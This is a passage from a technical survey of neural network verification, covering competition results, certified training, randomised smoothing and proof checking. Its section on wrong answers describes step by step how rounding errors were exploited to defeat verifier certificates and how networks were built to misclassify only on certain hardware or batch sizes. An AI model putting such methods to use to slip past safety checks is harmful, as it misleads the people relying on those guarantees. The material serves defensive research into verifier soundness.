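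Allowing larger changes to an image can make a query easier to settle. A benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers tests nine pairs of a network and an image, each with five sizes of change from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN found violations for 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved any of the other nine. The results appear to list each pair's queries from the smallest change to the largest, which would mean that eight of the nine undecided queries use the smallest change. A search can settle a query by finding one of the many violations that a large change allows, but if a small change allows none, only a proof can settle it.

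These classifiers also show how the activation function affects verification. They replace many values by their signs, −1 or +1. The sign function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so a plain gradient attack has no direction to follow. vibecheck settled 22 of the queries, PyRAT settled one, and the other tools settled none. In a power-grid benchmark whose networks contain sines, cosines and sigmoids, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 queries, while PyRAT settled only 40.

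The clearest evidence about unstable neurons comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose that the input z of some ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable, and its output is simply z. But z can also be written as:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both new ReLUs are unstable because z − 2 ranges from −1 to 1. A verifier that handles them separately misses that their difference is exactly linear.

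The competition took 20 older queries and added five rewritten versions of each. Here are the times in seconds for one of them:

| Version | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewritten, 1 | 16.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Rewritten, 2 | 23.9 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Rewritten, 3 | 78.7 | Unsolved | 1.1 |
| Rewritten, 4 | 131 | Unsolved | 1.0 |
| Rewritten, 5 | 154 | Unsolved | 1.1 |

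All six versions have the same inputs, outputs and specification, so the differences must come from how the network represents its function. α,β-CROWN was unaffected here, probably because its first bounds proved the property and it never had to split. So unstable neurons slow a verifier down only when its bounds are too loose to settle the query without splitting.

How a network was trained can affect how often a verifier times out more than the size of the allowed change does. In the run of 60,000 queries on certifiably trained classifiers, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of queries for a network trained for changes of 2/255. It timed out on 1.3% for a network of the same architecture trained and tested at 8/255, though that network was also much less accurate.

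### How much a simple verifier can do

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered the verifier SuperSimple partly to find out which benchmarks are too easy to separate good verifiers from basic ones. Although SuperSimple never splits a problem into smaller cases, it settled 46% of the main-track queries and finished ahead of four other tools.

Most of that success came from the attack. SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN (1,007 in total) but produced only 27% as many proofs. On the sentence-classifier benchmark, it found all 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple's share of settled queries falls to 32%.

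SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 malware classifier queries and α,β-CROWN settled all of them, so these queries are no longer useful for comparing verifiers. The CORA benchmark uses three kinds of image classifier and limits each query to about 30 seconds. SuperSimple settled 147 of its 180 queries, and the winner settled 152. No tool in the competition could settle the other 28, so the benchmark contains many easy queries and a few very hard ones.

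On other benchmarks, the designers removed easy queries in advance. For the classifiers with 100 and 200 classes, they excluded every image that plain CROWN could certify, and they filtered the transformer queries similarly. This largely explains why SuperSimple proved nothing on these three sets. Because of the filtering, the share of ordinary test images that the winner could certify for transformers may be higher or lower than its score of 123 out of 200, depending on how many images the filter removed for each reason.

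### A verifier written by AI

vibecheck came second, with 56 fewer settled queries than α,β-CROWN. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people produce by describing what they want and leaving an AI to write the code. Their group also entered nnenum, an older verifier that Bak had first published years earlier, and it came eleventh.

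The program combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It scored at least as high as α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. It fell furthest behind on the traffic signs, the certifiably trained classifiers and VGG-16.

Most of these techniques were already in the literature, and Bak and Wehbe describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". Many of the benchmarks had also been public for at least a year, so the AI could test its work against them. The result is strong evidence that AI can now assemble known verification methods into a competitive tool within weeks, but weaker evidence that AI has increased the size of network that verifiers can handle, because α,β-CROWN settled almost all the same kinds of query.

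### Memory and multiple graphics processors

A query can also fail because it does not fit into memory. During bound propagation, a graphics processor must hold both the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split this load between two 48 GB graphics processors, using two techniques that AI companies developed for training large models.

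Tensor parallelism divides each matrix multiplication between processors, so with two processors each stores and computes half of every layer. The largest test network had 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output, with more than a billion weights taking up about 4 GB. Computing CROWN bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs needed 26.8 GB on a single processor and 13.5 GB on each of two. The experiment measured memory use and did not prove a useful property, and the computation would have fitted on one processor.

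The bounds also get looser in deeper networks, because the program uses interval arithmetic for some hidden layers to limit communication between processors. For a digit classifier labelled 256×2, the bounds matched those computed on one processor to within rounding error. For the deeper 256×4 version they differed by up to 5.6, and for 256×6 by almost 800. They were still correct but far too loose to prove much.

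Fully sharded data parallelism avoids this problem. Each processor stores half of the weights, fetches the other half of each layer's weights just before using that layer, and then deletes the copy. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for networks with layers at least 4,096 neurons wide.

Neither saving helps much with branch and bound, where the weights take up little of the memory. α-CROWN keeps a separate slope for each unstable neuron, for each output condition and each case it is processing. For the 256×6 digit classifier, the weights take up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB when the verifier handles 4,096 cases at a time. Sharing the weights between two processors raised peak memory use on each by 4 MB. For a larger classifier with 100 classes, the weights need about 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB.

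A verifier can reduce this load by processing fewer cases at once, but it then loses some of the speed that makes branch and bound practical. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step should be to divide the slopes between processors.

### More expressive specifications

The range of properties that people can state has grown along with the networks. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express many conditions directly, so researchers sometimes built part of the specification into the network. One benchmark concerns a controller that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. Its output y must stay close to a linear function of its inputs x:

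Ax + b − m ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + m

Here m is the permitted error. The old format did not allow comparisons between an output and an expression in the inputs, so the benchmark's developers added connections that carry the inputs to the last layer, plus a layer that computes the difference. The developers of the power-grid benchmark similarly had to put the physical equations, with their sines and cosines, inside the network.

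VNN-LIB 2.0 allows linear and nonlinear arithmetic on inputs and outputs, as well as conditions that involve several networks or several uses of one network. Users can therefore state monotonicity directly, or require a compressed network's outputs to stay within 0.1 of the original's. The format does not make such queries easier to solve, because the verifier still has to bound every expression in them.

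In 2026 every main-track benchmark had a version in the new format, and four of the six benchmarks in the smaller extended track existed only in that format. One of those four checks whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. All 50 of its properties are false, and four tools found a violation of each one. In another new ACAS Xu set, only α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, while PyRAT settled 40 and vibecheck 38.

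### Networks inside control loops

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. To prove that a car keeps a safe distance for a minute, it isn't enough to bound the network's output once. If s is the state of the car and its surroundings, N the network and f the physical model, then each step computes:

next s = f(s, N(s))

Tools such as CORA and NNV start with a set of possible system states and, at each step, compute a set that contains every state that could follow. If that set is wider than necessary, the next step starts from the excess too. If every step made the set 5% wider than necessary, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times as wide as necessary. Even a small network can therefore be hard to verify over a long period. ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying dynamical systems, has had a category for neural network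 controllers since 2019.

A different approach avoids following the system through time. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state and must decrease at each step until the system reaches its target. The verifier looks for a state in the chosen region where V fails to decrease:

V(f(s, N(s))) ≥ V(s)

If no such state exists and the system cannot leave the region, it must approach the target however long it runs. The controller, physical model and V can be combined into one larger network, so checking for such a state is an ordinary verification query. The quadrotor benchmark works this way.

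The guarantee depends on the physical model. The benchmark's developers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that ReLU verifiers could handle the queries. A proof therefore shows that the controller stabilises this learned model. Extending the proof to the original equations would also require a bound on the difference between the two, and even those equations only approximate a real aircraft.

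## Training for certifiability and certifying by sampling

A verifier checks a finished network and cannot change it. Researchers have found two ways to avoid much of the computation that exact checking requires. They can train the network so that simple bounds on its outputs are tight, or they can accept a guarantee that has a small chance of being wrong.

### Training on worst-case bounds

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. If the right class leads wrong class i by mᵢ points, the usual loss for one image is:

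ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ))

Training for robustness should use the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause, but finding it exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss that an attack finds, which may be too low. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the highest loss. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on each lead, usually by interval bound propagation (IBP), and substitutes these bounds for mᵢ in the formula.

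Suppose the right class leads two others by 3 and 4 points, which gives a loss of 0.07. If intervals guarantee leads of only −1 and 0.5 after any allowed change, the certified loss is 1.46. Once training raises both bounds above zero, the intervals alone prove that the network is robust at this image.

Training can raise these bounds by narrowing the intervals. One way is to keep a ReLU's input below zero, so that the neuron adds nothing to the width of later intervals. This helps explain why certified training leaves few unstable neurons.

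### Why looser bounds can train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) found that networks trained with tighter relaxations had lower certified robustness than networks trained with interval bounds. This is surprising because tighter bounds overstate the worst case by less.

Tighter bounds can make training harder. Training takes many small steps, each guided by how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, but tighter bounds can jump. For a neuron with output h and input z between l and u, CROWN commonly uses the lower line h ≥ 0 if −l is larger than u, and h ≥ z otherwise. With l = −1, the lowest point of that line is 0 when u = 0.99 and −1 when u = 1.01. A tiny change in one weight can therefore cause a large change in the loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*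 (2024) tries to remove this obstacle by smoothing the loss.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that interval training, unlike training with other relaxations, also brings the intervals closer to the network's true output ranges.

Pure interval training still costs a lot of accuracy, so current methods combine bounds with attacks. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging input and propagates intervals only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum:

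α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss from an attack)

Either loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not certify the network. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network.

Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with guidance from a teacher, a second network trained only on attacks. The network being trained, called the student, learns to match its output probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the original. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others, but matching the teacher sets a finite target for that lead. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, the target lead is ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

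### What certified training achieves

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the six classifiers, all trained with MTL-IBP, in the run of 60,000 queries with a 1,000-second limit. The queries in the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark come from this run. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200.

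| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

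At 2/255, the wide network may look less robust than the normal one only because the verifier timed out on some queries. If all the images in those queries were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the normal network.

The loss of accuracy is clearest where Melis and colleagues compare each student with its teacher, which has the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67% of unmodified images correctly and the student 79.21%. At 8/255, the figures were 73.55% and 53.69%. But α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images for either teacher, even with 1,000 seconds per image, while it certified the students on 65.08% of images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255.

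Progress has been uneven across benchmarks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically searched 300 training configurations for each method and benchmark. For TinyImageNet, they found an MTL-IBP network with 39.75% standard and 30.67% certified accuracy, the latter higher than for either network in the table. But for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training reached 50.98% standard and 35.35% certified accuracy, so years of newer methods have improved certified accuracy for ReLU networks by less than a percentage point. SortNet, which uses a different architecture, reached 40.39% certified accuracy.

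Some published scores are also too high because researchers often choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. They set aside a fifth of the training images for this, so some of the drop may come from training on less data.

They also found that cutting most of the verification time made little difference to comparisons between methods. On CIFAR-10, reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per query left the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the lower limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

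### Lipschitz networks

Another way to make a network certifiable is to limit how quickly its outputs can change. A function F is L-Lipschitz if the distance between F(x) and F(x′) is never more than L times the distance between x and x′. Here distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius of a classifier whose scores have this property:

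R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4, no input change smaller than about 0.35 can alter the class. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises. Computing R takes one run of the network and no sampling.

It is hard to build an accurate network with a small known L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but ten layers with constants of 3 would give L = 59,049, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at 1 or below, often by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances. Training must also widen the gap between the scores, because even with L = 1, the certified radius is tiny if the gap is.

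In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Their network alternates orthogonal matrices with shifts that move some values by one position in the image. The shifts let neighbouring positions interact without changing any distance. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 reached 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

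These networks are much larger than exact verifiers can usually handle for changes to a whole image, but the method does not work for every network of that size. Standard attention layers, for example, have no finite L because they multiply together values computed from the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

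Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input and runs the original network, called the base classifier, on the result. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to output under this noise.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before this vote can change. If the top class has probability at least p, with p above ½, the certified Euclidean radius is:

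R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. Their full theorem gives a larger radius if the second most likely class is known to have a probability below 1 − p.

Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the top class occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the input moves straight towards it. If the top class receives 90% of the votes, this boundary is 1.28σ from the original input. In the example, a move of 0.3 would leave the top class with at least 75% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 would put the centre of the cloud on the boundary and leave 50%. A base classifier could have such a boundary, so no method that uses only p can certify a larger radius.

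The true probability of the top class is unknown, so the procedure runs the base classifier on many noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound as p. Suppose that all n copies receive the same class. With a 0.1% chance of error, p is then 0.001 to the power 1/n, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
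| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote needs many samples to certify a large radius. Hu and colleagues report that certification typically takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They also argue that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that certified a million inputs could issue about a thousand unjustified certificates, although many of those predictions might still be robust.

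The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A tiny change to the input may still fool the base classifier, so a deployed system also has to take a vote for every prediction. It can only estimate that vote by sampling, which adds another chance of error.

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to classify. The base classifier must therefore handle heavy noise, and early methods trained it on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes an alternative that puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser can be a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. It is run from the step whose noise level matches σ. The theorem still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier.

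*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that this combination achieved state-of-the-art results with existing models. It allows smoothing to be used with large, accurate networks. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% standard accuracy. That study tested certification on only 250 images, so a certified accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

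*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by using a linear approximation of the network near the input to calculate the effect of the noise, so its guarantee probably also depends on how accurate that approximation is.

### Conformal guarantees

The probabilistic option in the verifier NNV uses conformal inference, which gives a weaker guarantee. It draws random inputs from the allowed set, records the network's outputs and uses them to predict the range of the next output. For the small example network, the largest y among 999 random inputs would typically be about 1.996. One more input drawn the same way has at least a 99.9% chance of giving a y no larger than the largest recorded, averaged over all possible draws. The true maximum is 2, so this guarantee, like any estimate from random inputs, does not cover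 the worst case. The method scales well because it does not analyze the network's internal structure.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Chance of error | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training and a verifier | The trained network, on every input in the set | None, if the verifier is sound | From one bound computation to a long search |
| Lipschitz network | The trained network, on every input within R | None, if L is correct | One run |
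| Randomised smoothing | The noisy vote, on every input within R | Small and stated | Thousands of runs or more |
| Conformal inference | A new random input from the set | Small and stated | Many runs for each set |

Certified accuracies from different methods are often not comparable, because the methods measure changes to the input differently. Certified training usually allows every value of an image to change by up to ε, while smoothing and LipNeXt limit the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. The radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example covers a change of almost 3/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. For an image with 150,528 values, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, the same radius covers a change of only about 0.4/255 to every value.

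## When a verifier's answer can be wrong

A verifier based on a sound method can still give a wrong answer. Most verifiers prove statements about exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations. Verifiers also contain programming errors.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits. There, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. Double precision keeps about sixteen digits and gives the right answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the subtraction comes first.

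A neuron may add thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. It can also vary between runs on the same machine. A different order normally changes the output only slightly, but it can change the class of an input almost exactly on the boundary between two classes.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this effect to break certificates from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues developed. They trained one classifier for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, then treated each test image as follows:

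1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it, so that a slightly darker version would fail.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed change to this image that leaves the correct class ahead by almost nothing.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values, keeping those that reduce the lead, until the running network chooses another class.

Researchers tried 32 images for each of two classifiers with five programs for computing convolutions, all available in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out.

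| Program for convolutions | Digits, out of 32 | Photographs, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors. Some of the failures may come from rounding inside MIPVerify, whose solver also uses floating-point numbers. The images lie at the edge of robustness by design, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all certificates are false.

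Looser bounds leave more room for rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard designed a network that CROWN falsely certified. The winning score led by only 10⁻⁷. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ would make the lead look normal, but it would also enlarge the rounding error by the same factor. A small safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, therefore gives no guarantee against someone who can choose the network.

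### Networks that change with the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that give wrong answers only on certain machines. They gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. One result leaves the classifier unaffected, and the other makes it choose wrong classes. Accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Another version depended on the order of addition. On the same graphics processor and with the same library, its accuracy was 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten.

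They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. Every image had a possible execution that gave the wrong class, so a configuration passed if it certified none of them.

| What activates the misbehaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| A different precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

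The hardest version did not misbehave in any of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried, although some orders of addition would activate it.

Some verifiers guard against rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This keeps the real-number result inside the bounds, but the result on another machine may lie outside them. For example, when 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is computed from left to right in single precision, every step is exact, so both bounds are 2. A machine that computes 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ instead loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0. Szász and colleagues proved that interval, zonotope and CROWN-style methods all have this weakness.

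Bound propagation can cover the deployed program if it always uses the same precision and order of operations, and the verifier follows both. The proof then applies only to that setup. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the program can round away any numerical error. This changes the network, and verifying finite-precision arithmetic can be harder still in the worst case.

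### Witnesses that fail on another machine

Rounding also affects SAT answers. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a specification on one machine but satisfied it on the machine that checked the answers. They had not seen this in earlier years, and they published results under two rules. One required an exact violation, and the other accepted inputs that missed it by up to 10⁻⁶. The numbers of incorrect results or missing witnesses were:

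| Tool | Exact violation required | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The more lenient rule produced more errors because its tolerance let more inputs count as violations, and each of these could turn another tool's UNSAT answer into an error. For each tool, the number of accepted UNSAT answers fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose.

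Some of those UNSAT answers may have been right, because a tolerance allows an output that only comes close to violating a property to count as a violation. In the small example network, y never exceeds 2, so the query "can y reach 2.0000005?" is UNSAT. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input (1, 0) counts as a violation because its output, 2, is within 10⁻⁶ of 2.0000005. One tool could then prove the original property while another received credit for refuting it.

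Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The witness's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing network files, on an ordinary processor. If the output also violates the property exactly, the witness is correct and can show that another tool's UNSAT answer is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the answer goes into a separate category that still earns full points but cannot count against a tool that answered UNSAT.

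This makes the scoring repeatable, but the reference run also rounds, so a witness very close to the boundary can be valid in that run and invalid in real arithmetic, or the reverse.

### Tests with known answers

When one tool returns UNSAT and no other tool finds a violation, comparing their answers cannot reveal a mistake. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues recount that the organisers later found these answers unsound because of problems with an external solver. That error is a reason for caution about ACT's perfect score on vision transformers in 2026, which is unconfirmed.

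SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted errors that attacks miss, provides queries whose correct answer is SAT. About half of its original queries have no planted error, so developers cannot assume that every answer should be SAT. Zhou and colleagues used it to test four verifiers and found false proofs from three:

- On two networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties when they split neurons. Average pooling replaces each small block of values by its mean. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the distance between blocks always equals their width. The library gave wrong bounds, without a warning, when this was not true. Its developers have since fixed the error.
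- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on one network with tanh activations and two small vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver but did not find the exact cause.

The pooling error also shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence that a result is correct. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate tools, but both had the error because they used the same library.

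Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark includes networks known to have a violating input and networks known to have none. Like the clause-counting network in the hardness proof, each network has a violating input exactly when a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. The benchmark uses 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with up to 100 variables each. To exclude fractional assignments, each network has a second output that is positive whenever any input coordinate lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a violating input must keep that output at or below 0.

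The 2026 competition included both benchmarks. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, answered all 100 SAT ReLU queries correctly, while the organisers marked 14 of SuperSimple's answers and one of CORA's as incorrect. On SoundnessBench, they penalised NeuralSAT eight times and α,β-CROWN once. The organisers penalised both false proofs and missing or invalid witnesses, so a penalty alone does not identify a bug. Passing such a test is also limited evidence of soundness, because the test cannot reveal an error in an operation that its networks never use.

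### Proofs that another program can check

An UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample to run through the network, so users normally have to trust the verifier's code. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, note that verifiers can have more than 20,000 lines of code, which makes bugs inevitable. A developer can make the verifier save a proof for a much simpler program to check, instead of proving all the verifier's code correct.

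In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the Marabou verifier to produce proofs. Each proof is a tree of the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers, called Farkas coefficients, that combine the linear equations into an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

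For the example network and the query "can y reach 2.5?", the equations are:

- A: x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
- B: x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
- C: h₁ + h₂ − y = 0
- D, if neuron 1 is active: z₁ − h₁ = 0
- E, if neuron 2 is active: z₂ − h₂ = 0

The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and y is at least 2.5. The tree has three branches. The multipliers are 1 for the equations listed and 0 for the rest.

| Case | Equations added | Left-hand side of the sum | Largest possible value |
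|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | C | h₁ + h₂ − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | A + C + D | x₁ + x₂ + h₂ − y | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both active | A + B + C + D + E | 2x₁ − y | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

Each sum must equal 0 because every equation in it equals 0, but the bounds keep the sum at or below −0.5. No input can satisfy both conditions, so all three cases are impossible.

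The checker must also confirm that each split covers both states of a neuron and that the proof starts from the right query. The case with neuron 1 inactive uses the bound h₂ ≤ 2, which the proof must derive separately. Equation B gives z₂ ≤ 2, and a ReLU with an input of at most 2 has an output of at most 2.

The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If rounding errors in them mean the sum no longer stays below 0, the checker rejects the proof. A correct checker that uses exact arithmetic will therefore never accept a false proof, even from a faulty verifier.

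On the ACAS Xu networks, producing proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query. Isac and colleagues covered ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions but not sigmoid or tanh. Proofs can become very large because they record every case. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reduced their size by 37% to 82% and the checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *PICID* (2025) uses the same proofs to learn from conflicts during the search, which may offset some of the extra running time.

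A verifier may also have to switch off some of its optimisations to produce proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this for one optimisation, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. One part of the proof shows that the simpler network satisfies the specification, and the other shows that the replacement is valid. The implementation uses Marabou for verification and CORA for simplification.

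The checker needs to be trustworthy too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover in which developers can prove programs correct. Such a checker could also let a proof about a whole system use results about its network, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) concerns proofs of this kind.

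Marabou's proof format suits verifiers based on simplex, but most leading tools rely on bound propagation. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* therefore introduces a format that does not depend on any particular verifier. It records the tree of neuron states and comes with a checking algorithm that the researchers proved correct. They also showed that existing verifiers can produce such proofs efficiently.

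Another approach is to prove part of the verifier correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for VERAPAK in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*. Using Dafny, a programming language with automatic proof checking, they proved that the component that divides up the problem always finishes and divides it correctly. The proof does not cover the routines that examine each part, because they are interchangeable.

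Proof production is not yet a condition of entry to the competition. Ladner and colleagues describe required UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal.

### What a checked proof still assumes

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a particular set of constraints has no solution. People still have to make sure that the specification expresses what they want, which can be hard, as the faulty second ACAS Xu property showed. They must also record the verifier's answers correctly, because if they count a timeout as a proof, a sound tool will seem to have certified something it did not.

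The constraints also have to describe the right network. A program produces them by reading the model file and translating each layer. If it misreads the stride of a pooling layer, a proof checker that starts from the resulting constraints would accept a valid proof about the wrong network. A proof also stops applying if someone retrains the network or compresses its weights after verification.

Finally, the software and hardware that run the network must match the arithmetic in the proof. Exact arithmetic in the checker makes the proof reliable for the real-number network but does not account for rounding in the deployed program. For verifiers that account for this rounding, Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations the results cover. That description would need to include settings that users may change casually, such as how many images the program classifies at once.

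## How asking for a hidden trigger differs from asking for robustness

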